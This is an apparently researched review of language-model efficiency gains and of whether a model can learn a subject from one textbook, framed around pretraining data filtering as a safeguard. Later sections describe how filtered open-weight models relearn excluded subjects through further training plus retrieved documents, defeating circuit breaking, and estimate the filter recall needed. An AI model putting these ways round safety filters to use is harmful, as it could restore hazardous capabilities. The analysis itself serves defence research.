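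One common way to measure efficiency gains is to pick a level of performance and track the least computation any model needed to reach it. A few unusual pairs of models can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation, which would compound to a 240-million-fold saving over a year. The result also depends on the level chosen. In computer vision, the computation needed halved every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy and every 0.7 months for 88 percent. The high figure in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a LessWrong post, is for models that reach a level others have already reached, and the discussion of the post includes doubts that progress is that fast.

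The gains may also depend on scale. Epoch AI describes a study by Gundlach and colleagues that compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation at a budget of 10^15 operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 operations, the reduction would exceed 20,000-fold. Most of it would come from the move to transformers and the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues. Much of the apparent progress could therefore come from a few old inventions that become more useful as computing budgets grow, rather than from a steady stream of new ones. But the extrapolation covers more than five orders of magnitude, so it is suggestive at best.

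### Better text or better training

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that developers have mainly improved their training data. He compares Llama 2, trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, with Qwen 3, trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 probably retains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't measure that.

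Patel also argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that if secret training settings were behind most of the progress, rivals would find it harder to catch up. A rival can collect training data by querying a company's model, but it can't get the company's training settings that way. Yet open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months.

An experiment that Patel published in 2026 tests the idea directly, though on small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters chose a published training recipe (the model design, optimiser and settings) and a public corpus, then trained a model with each recipe on each corpus. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The corpora began with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages that Reddit users had linked to, and ended with UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

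The experimenters compared models by their scores on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Comparing loss would have been unfair, because a model does best on text that resembles its own training corpus. They calculated how much less computation a newer recipe or corpus needed to match an older one's score. All the models used the same tokenizer and context length, and each computing budget, up to 10^19 operations, had its own best model size.

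At the largest budget, the newest corpus reduced the computation needed 12-fold, or 1.51-fold per year, and the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold, or 1.24-fold per year. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, about two thirds of the progress came from data and one third from recipes.

The experimenters consider the two kinds of progress mostly independent, because a model that adds a recipe effect to a corpus effect explains 88 percent of the variation in test scores. But if the gains were fully independent, the 2025 recipe on the 2025 corpus should need about 44 times less computation than the 2019 pair. The measured joint gain of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. The two gains may overlap, or the measurements may be noisier than they look. The full grid had just one training run per combination of recipe and corpus.

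None of these figures is a data-efficiency multiplier, because text was not scarce in the experiment. Under the recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues, 10^19 operations are enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens, which even OpenWebText could supply without repetition. If a training method had helped the model learn more from each page, the gain would have appeared only as less computation.

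The largest pretraining runs also use some 50 million times more computation than the experiment did. Patel acknowledges that at such scales recipes could become more important relative to data. Small models benefit most from clean text, as work by Mohri and colleagues also suggests, so better data may matter less at the frontier. Recipes may matter more there, since much of the research on them has aimed to keep very large training runs stable and affordable, which brings little benefit at the experiment's scale of 10^19 operations. The experiment also left out synthetic data, text written by experts and everything after pretraining.

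The choice of test probably also favoured data. The Pile, a 2020 corpus that includes research papers, code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText, most likely because OLMES scores depend on knowledge of ordinary English web prose. One reader replied that the comparison should have used a measure closer to loss. Gundlach's study, which did measure loss, accounted for all but a factor of about three of the 22,000-fold saving that Ho and colleagues' trend implies, which seems to leave little for better data to explain. But a participant in a forum discussion of the study pointed out that better data probably improves scores on practical tasks much more than it improves loss.

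A guest on Patel's podcast disputed the broader claim that progress depends on paying human experts for data. The guest estimated that progress would be less than 25 percent slower if each company had held that spending at about $100 million a year, because companies spend far more on researchers and experiments. The estimate doesn't contradict Patel's experiment, which tested filtered web text, since better filters also come from research.

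### The supply of text

Developers had little reason to use text sparingly while the web could supply more. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate includes only text good enough for training and allows for repetition. They give an 80 percent chance that developers will be using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

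The date when developers exhaust the stock of text depends partly on how they balance model size against the amount of training text. If they followed the recipe of Hoffmann and colleagues, they would run out in about 2028. Many instead train smaller models on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. With five times the usual overtraining, the date becomes 2027, and with a hundred times it would have been 2025. The largest published corpora, at 40 trillion tokens, are well below the stock of 300 trillion, but Patel's upper estimate for the leading models, hundreds of trillions, would already use all of it.

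The forecast has changed before. Villalobos and colleagues say their 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024, though PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* gives that earlier date as 2026. They then raised their estimate of the stock fivefold because carefully filtered web pages had proved as useful as books and papers, and another two- to fivefold because models can train on the same text several times. The new forecast has lasted longer, and Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 still quotes it, according to Data Stewards' *AI summer data winter*.

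Some people think the shortage has already arrived. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* cites Elon Musk's claim that developers have exhausted all human data and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's remark that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined disagrees and notes that nearly all models have drawn on the public web. Villalobos and colleagues leave out private messages, which they expect legal problems to keep out of large-scale training. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) mentions reports of disappointing results from very large pretraining runs. Most of these reports attribute the results to a lack of good text, but Redwood Research thinks the public evidence also fits the simpler explanation that more pretraining no longer helps as much.

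A shortage of data would make data efficiency more valuable. Developers could first train larger models on the same data, which Villalobos and colleagues think could bring as much progress as up to a hundredfold increase in computing ordinarily would, before progress levels off. After that, developers would need synthetic data, other kinds of data or more efficient learning. Villalobos and colleagues expect these efforts to succeed because companies will spend much more on them. Greater investment makes success more likely, but it isn't enough to predict the size of the gain.

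### What people expect to close the gap

Byrnes expects someone to find a much better learning algorithm, because the brain already uses one. He guesses that a system with human-level ability and speed could run on something like a single gaming graphics card, and that training it from scratch would need no more hardware than that. He bases this mainly on an estimate of how much computing the brain does, and secondarily on the brain's sample efficiency. If he is right, the advance could come suddenly and be within reach of almost anyone.

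The LessWrong post on the efficiency gap predicts that progress will come from known methods, including models that learn to simulate their environment and practise in the simulation, repeated learning from past experience, synthetic data and larger networks. Most of these methods save data by using more computation, so the post predicts that training a human-level system will take at least a thousand times more computation than the best consumer graphics card can provide. If so, large companies would have efficient learners first. An attacker who wanted to teach a filtered open-weight model from one textbook might also need a great deal of computing power.

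Patel doubts that making current models larger can close the gap. He says the AI labs plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. No company has shown that this strategy works.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) defends a version of this plan. It predicts that AI systems will match human researchers while still learning less efficiently than people, because they can make up for that with speed, numbers and a huge stock of human writing about current methods. Rapid progress in AI research would then produce systems at least as sample-efficient as people. Forethought suggests this could happen through better training from scratch, better in-context learning, synthetic data, or an entirely new approach. It is unsure about better training from scratch, partly because it is unclear how much training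 efficiency has improved so far.

The plan faces a problem that Forethought calls a "paradigm tax". Today's models understand the transformer because they have read millions of explanations and programs that use it, not just the original paper. When an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist yet, and a model that learns poorly from a few documents will struggle to use its own invention. The system can generate its own examples, but this takes computation, and models may learn less from them than from human writing. Forethought expects this problem to slow progress but not stop it.

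A shortage of computing power might be a more serious obstacle. If methods improve mainly because developers use them at larger scales, automated researchers can't make fast progress with a fixed number of chips. Epoch AI's review concludes that a runaway improvement in software is less likely than its author had believed, though still possible. Ho gives about a 15 percent chance that automating AI research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year. The gap between people and models is also five orders of magnitude, but it measures the text they learn from rather than computation.

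Others see the gap as a reason to expect slow progress. The LessWrong post cites Yarrow Bouchard, who argues that human-level AI is not close because nobody knows how to make models learn as efficiently as people do. Bouchard and Byrnes agree that something important is missing but disagree on how soon someone might find it. None of these writers predicts a year in which models will reach human-level sample efficiency.

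### How many years it might take

If data efficiency improved by a constant factor r each year, closing a gap of G would take

t = ln G / ln r

years. The table applies this to the roughly 100,000-fold gap between people and models, and to the 2,000-fold gap that might remain if developers combined all the methods in the previous section.

| Assumed yearly gain in data efficiency | Years to close a 100,000-fold gap | Years to close a 2,000-fold gap |
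|---|---|---|
| 1.24 times (the recipe gain in Patel's experiment) | 54 | 35 |
| 1.73 times (an equal share of a threefold saving in computation) | 21 | 14 |
| 3 times | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| 10 times | 5 | 3.3 |

These are conditional calculations, not forecasts. The first three rates come from measurements of computation, and the last is Ho's guess about it. Using 3 or 10 as a rate of data efficiency assumes that all the savings are in text and that none come from cleaner corpora or smaller models. Slowrun measures text saved, but only on a very small corpus, and its published multipliers cover too few months to fit a trend.

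For filtering, the relevant gap may be much smaller. The biology models of O'Brien and colleagues had not fully caught up after the equivalent of a thousand textbooks. If a model needed exactly a thousand, marginal efficiency would have to improve a thousandfold before one was enough. That would take 6.3 years if efficiency tripled every year, or 3 years if it increased tenfold every year. Leading models know far more of the surrounding science than those models did, so they may already be closer to learning enough from one textbook, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

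Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone reduced the computation needed 7-fold (with a range of 3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. A jump of that size would still leave most of a 100,000-fold gap, but Gundlach's results suggest that the advantage of a new design can grow greatly with scale, so early experiments might understate it. Such changes can also spread quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that during 2025, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers became central to training every leading model.

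## What a model can learn from a single textbook

A model can consult a textbook in its prompt during a conversation, or it can train on the book and keep what it learns in its weights. Models can already make good use of a book in the prompt. Training on the book's plain text usually teaches them little, but training works much better if a language model first turns the book into a much larger set of study material.

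### A language from one grammar book

The best-known test of the first route is Machine Translation from One Book, which Tanzer and colleagues introduced in a 2024 paper. A model has to translate between English and Kalamang, a Papuan language with almost no presence on the web, so the model can't have learned much of it in pretraining. *Cartridges* (2025) lists the materials as a grammar of Kalamang, a bilingual word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations. The grammar is a book of about 500 pages for linguists that explains the language's sounds, word forms and sentence structure, with over a thousand translated example sentences.

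The usual score, chrF, measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. A variant, chrF++, also accounts for word order. Even a useless translation shares some strings with the reference by chance, so scores of 10 to 15 mean very little.

The benchmark also includes a person who learned from the materials, but the comparison is weak. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) notes that this person may have kept learning from the test sentences. Google's Gemini team later asked the same person, who was not fluent, to grade their own translations as well as the models'. The test had only 50 sentences in each direction, all short and easy.

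To find out which part of the book helps, Aycock and colleagues separated the example sentences and word pairs from the explanations. They gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model whose prompt can hold the whole book, and tested it on all 100 sentences. The table shows the chrF++ scores.

| In the prompt | Tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
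| Explanations from the book | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples from the book | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word in the test sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Book's sentences, word list and 400 more sentences | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more sentences | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |

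The explanations make up four fifths of the book but help less than a plain word list. They still score higher than an empty prompt, perhaps only because they mention Kalamang words. Across all the prompts, Aycock and colleagues could predict the score from the share of the test sentences' words that appeared in the prompt, and the explanations added nothing significant beyond that.

Translation may be a poor test of whether a model understands grammar, so the researchers also had the model tell correct Kalamang sentences from scrambled ones and label the parts of words. The example sentences again helped more than the whole book. The best prompt combined these examples with a description of the language's features, such as word order, using a linguistic database's standard categories. This description was nearly as long as the book's explanations, so the model could apparently use grammatical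 facts in a standardised form but not as the book explains them.

Other researchers have found similar results. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports that excerpts from grammar books did little for translation from Manchu, though they helped with some sentences. *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* (2025) describes a way to test explanations alone, using new languages made by enciphering French and Latin. According to a summary in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* (Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues, 2026), models learned something from the explanations but had trouble with complex grammar.

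Later scores on the Kalamang benchmark are hard to compare because researchers use different prompts and measures. In one result in *MiniMax-01* (2025), the model Qwen-Long scored 16.6 without the book, 48.5 with half of it and 45.9 with all of it. In another, its score rose from 30.1 without the book to 53.1 with half of it, but only to 32.2 with all of it. The relevant passages may be harder to find in a longer prompt.

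Šnajdr and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, to make better use of such materials. They gave it dictionary entries, sample sentences and grammar passages for eleven languages and dialects other than Kalamang, and rewarded it for translations with a high chrF score. When given similar excerpts for Kalamang, the trained model scored 34.6 on translation from English, compared with 25.6 before the training. Its score fell to 16.9 without the excerpts, so it had learned to use reference material rather than simply learning Kalamang. Removing the grammar passages lowered the score by 1.5 points, removing the sentences by 7.3 and removing the dictionary by 8.4.

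None of these results come from the leading models of late 2026, which would probably do better. The benchmark may also understate what a model can learn from an ordinary textbook. A book on cheesemaking, for example, explains its methods in English and in terms of milk, acid and temperature, all of which a model has already learned about. Aycock and colleagues say their results don't mean models cannot understand books in general.

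### A filtered model with a search tool

A filtered model that finds a document on the subject removed from its training data is in a similar position to a model given a Kalamang grammar, except that it doesn't have to learn a new language. In the experiment with paper abstracts described earlier, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues answered the questions well once they had the abstract, so filtering the training corpus does not stop a model from using what it reads.

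A search tool makes it easier to teach a model through its prompt, because the tool can supply just the relevant page. In the Kalamang experiment, 800 tokens of well-chosen examples worked better than the whole book for translating from English. Wei expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research, because they can look up material in this way.

O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool adds little danger, because anyone who can give a model the tool could search for the material themselves. This is true of simple facts, but the argument is less convincing for material that takes skill to find or understand, since a model may be better at both than its user. The planning trial with Claude Opus 4 suggests that a model's help can be large, although some of the help in that trial may have come from the model's memory.

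The same experiments also tested circuit breaking, which is extra training that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever it processes text on a chosen subject. Models trained this way failed to answer the questions even when the abstract was in the prompt. But none of the defences worked when the researchers both trained the models further on the excluded subject and supplied the abstract. An attacker can do both to an open-weight model. This combined attack is much easier to prevent with a closed model, because the developer can refuse to train it on such text and can check what its search tool returns.

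### Why plain training on one book teaches little

A corpus filter is supposed to block the second route, training the book into the weights. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, tested this route on 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens, about as much as four of the 300,000-token textbooks described earlier. They continued training Llama 3 8B on this text and tuned the number of passes over it. The model then answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the texts without access to the texts themselves. It scored below the 39.5 percent it had achieved before the extra training. Guessing would score 25 percent.

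Part of the reason may be that heavy training on a narrow collection damages a model's general command of English. The other likely reason is that a book states most facts only once or twice, and in few forms. If a novel mentions that the lighthouse keeper is Marta's uncle, a model trained on that sentence may be unable to say who Marta's uncle is, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. Yang and colleagues cite evidence that a model needs hundreds or thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it well. Models know linear algebra because they train on textbooks and also on the web's many lecture notes, answers to students' questions and programs that use it.

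Plain training works if the text already has the form of the task. Aycock and colleagues trained a small translation model for about an hour on the 1,200 sentence pairs in the Kalamang grammar. It scored 34.2 on translation from English into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book in its prompt, but did clearly worse than Gemini on translation into English. A book of solved exercises might likewise teach a model more than a book of theory.

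### Turning a book into study material

Yang and colleagues got around the problem with a program called EntiGraph. It has a language model list the important people, places and concepts in a text. For a linear algebra textbook, these might include "vector", "linear space" and "singular value decomposition". The language model then writes a short document about how two or three of them are related in that text, and the program repeats this for many combinations. Thirty concepts form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, so even a short text yields a lot of material.

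EntiGraph expanded the 1.3 million tokens about 350-fold, to 455 million. After two training passes over this material, Llama 3 8B answered 56.2 percent of the questions correctly, still without seeing the texts while answering. Its accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of generated text. Simple paraphrases helped much less, and the team stopped producing them at 38 million tokens.

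The original model scored 60.4 percent when a search program put relevant passages in its prompt. Training on the generated text therefore provided about 80 percent of the benefit of being able to search the texts. The trained model scored 62.6 percent with the same search program, so training adds only about two points when the texts are still available.

The program adds no facts of its own, and Yang and colleagues offer a mathematical model of why it helps anyway. They treat knowledge as a set of links between concepts and assume that a language model memorises the links in its training text but can't combine them. If a book links A to B on one page and B to C on another, the model learns both links but not the one from A to C. A generated document about A and C supplies it. After t such documents, the share of all links that the model knows is roughly

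p + C × (1 − Σ μ_k (1 − a_k)^t)

Here p is the share of links that the book states outright, and C is roughly the share that a reader could work out by following chains. Some missing links are easier to fill in than others, so the formula divides them into kinds. μ_k is the fraction of kind k, and a_k is the chance that the next document fills in a particular link of that kind. As t grows, the sum shrinks towards zero and the model's knowledge approaches p + C. A curve of this shape fits the measured accuracy well.

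According to this formula, rewriting can bring out what follows from a book but can't supply a step that its author left out. In practice, the model that does the rewriting may add some of its own knowledge. Here that model was GPT-4, which answered only 51.3 percent of the questions without the texts. The much smaller Llama model ended up scoring higher than that, so it must have learned a good deal from the books themselves.

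### Letting the model choose how to study

EntiGraph treats every text the same way. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) instead had the model suggest ways to study each document, such as arranging events on a timeline, linking new facts to familiar ones or writing quiz questions. The model then carried out each suggestion, and the researchers used its output as training text.

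Lin and colleagues compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B with about 4 billion generated words each. On obscure questions about a small set of Wikipedia articles, repeating the articles raised accuracy from 7.4 to 15.9 percent. Paraphrases raised it to 25.7 percent, generated questions and answers to 47.9 percent, and Active Reading to 66.3 percent. The researchers think Active Reading did best because its material was the most varied. Generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts than Active Reading did, but taught the model less.

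Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia (2026), in *SIEVE*, tried to train the Kalamang materials into the weights of Qwen3 8B. They split the text into small pieces of information and generated 16,000 practice questions, each with the pieces it required. One copy of the model, the teacher, answered with those pieces in its prompt. Another copy, the student, saw only the question, and the training adjusted it to minimise

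KL(p_teacher(answer | question, pieces) ‖ p_student(answer | question))

KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so reducing it teaches the student to answer as if it had the pieces in front of it. The student's translations into English scored 24.5, compared with 15.9 for the original model and 19.1 for *Cartridges*, a method that stores a long text in compressed form for the model to load later. Asawa and colleagues say in one passage that this training can match having the book in the prompt, and in another that it falls short.

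The table sets these results beside each other. The Wikipedia and company rows come from the Active Reading experiments.

| Source text | Generated text | Before training | After plain training | After training on generated text | With source in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens | 455 million tokens | 39.5% | Below 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| About 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles | 4 billion words | 7.4% | 15.9% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
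| Companies' financial reports | 4 billion words | 6.0% | 10.5% | 26.8% | 44.4% |
| Kalamang materials, 50,000 tokens | 16,000 examples | 15.9 chrF | Not tested | 24.5 chrF | Probably somewhat higher |

The Wikipedia row is the only one in which training on the text worked as well as providing it with the questions, but it is also the least like learning a new subject. Llama's pretraining had already included those articles, so some of the gain may have come from strengthening facts it had partly learned. On the financial reports, where many questions require calculation or reasoning, the trained model still did far worse than the model that was given the reports.

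These methods need little source text but a lot of training text. At EntiGraph's ratio, a 300,000-token textbook would become 105 million tokens. Filtered models needed amounts of that order to relearn a missing subject: 40 million tokens in experiments by Roland and colleagues, and more than 300 million in those by O'Brien's team. So a model still can't learn a subject from 300,000 tokens of training, but someone with one textbook can use it to generate the rest of the training text.

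The two routes are connected, because a model has to understand the book in its prompt before it can write useful study material. In another *SIEVE* experiment, models had to learn 30 discount rules for a shop. Llama 3.1 8B got only 4.5 percent of prices right with the rules in its prompt, and 3.4 percent after training. Qwen3 8B could use the rules in its prompt, and after training it did better without them than it had with them. Lin and colleagues found that a model doesn't need a stronger teacher, since their 8-billion-parameter model learned slightly more from its own study material than from a 70-billion-parameter model's. Marginal efficiency, measured in source text, may therefore improve as models become better readers, even if they learn no more from each training token than they do now.

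### A chosen book and a stray one

In all these experiments, researchers chose the source text and made its contents a large part of the training. This method is already practical. *EVE* (2026), for example, describes a language model for Earth observation whose developers used Active Reading to produce training documents. The 17.5-fold saving in mathematics also came from training on a collection chosen for its subject.

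A textbook that gets past a filter normally receives no such treatment. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, a book of 300,000 tokens is one part in 50 million, and the model trains on it only once or a few times. Even deliberate repetition can leave the Wikipedia articles behind over a thousand questions largely unlearned, so one pass over a stray book should teach a small model very little.

That conclusion is less certain for the largest models. The experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters, and continued training on a narrow collection differs from including a book partway through pretraining. For example, Lin and colleagues found that when they expanded the training material to more of Wikipedia, mixing in ordinary pretraining text helped their model learn the target articles. A developer could test the textbook case by writing a manual for an invented board game, adding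 one copy to a pretraining corpus, and checking how well the trained model plays. If larger models played better after training on the same single copy, that would suggest filters need higher recall.

Someone with an open-weight model and a book can deliberately amplify the book and train the model on it, and filtering the original corpus doesn't prevent this. But they could also put the book in the prompt, which takes less effort and in most of these experiments is at least as effective. Training is mainly worthwhile if the material is too long for the prompt or the model has to use it constantly.

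The difference between a chosen book and a stray one will become smaller if developers amplify everything. Lin and colleagues suggest that Active Reading could become a standard part of pretraining, so that a model studies all new text by default. The effect on a filter can be estimated from the earlier recall formula. If rewriting turns each token that the filter misses into A tokens of equally useful training text, the filter needs a recall of

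r = 1 − n/(A × H)

where n is the amount of training text the model needs and H the amount of hazardous text in the unfiltered corpus. With an n of 10 million and an H of 100 million, the required recall is 90 percent without rewriting, 98 percent if A is 5, and 99.97 percent at EntiGraph's ratio of 350. These are upper estimates, since rewritten text eventually repeats itself. Nobody could afford the highest ratio for a whole corpus anyway, because 15 trillion tokens would become over 5,000 trillion. Light rewriting of everything is more plausible, with heavy rewriting only for selected collections.

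Selection can also be automatic. *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches a pretraining corpus for related material, groups it by topic, plans tables of contents and writes complete textbooks. It produced 686,000 textbooks, containing 32 billion tokens, in more than 15,000 disciplines. Tao and colleagues found that training on these books worked better than training on separate rewrites of the same kind of material. Such a program could in principle assemble a textbook on an excluded subject from fragments that a filter had missed, without anyone having asked for it. The program also makes this problem easier to catch, because a person can read through 15,000 discipline names in a few days and remove the unwanted ones before it writes anything.
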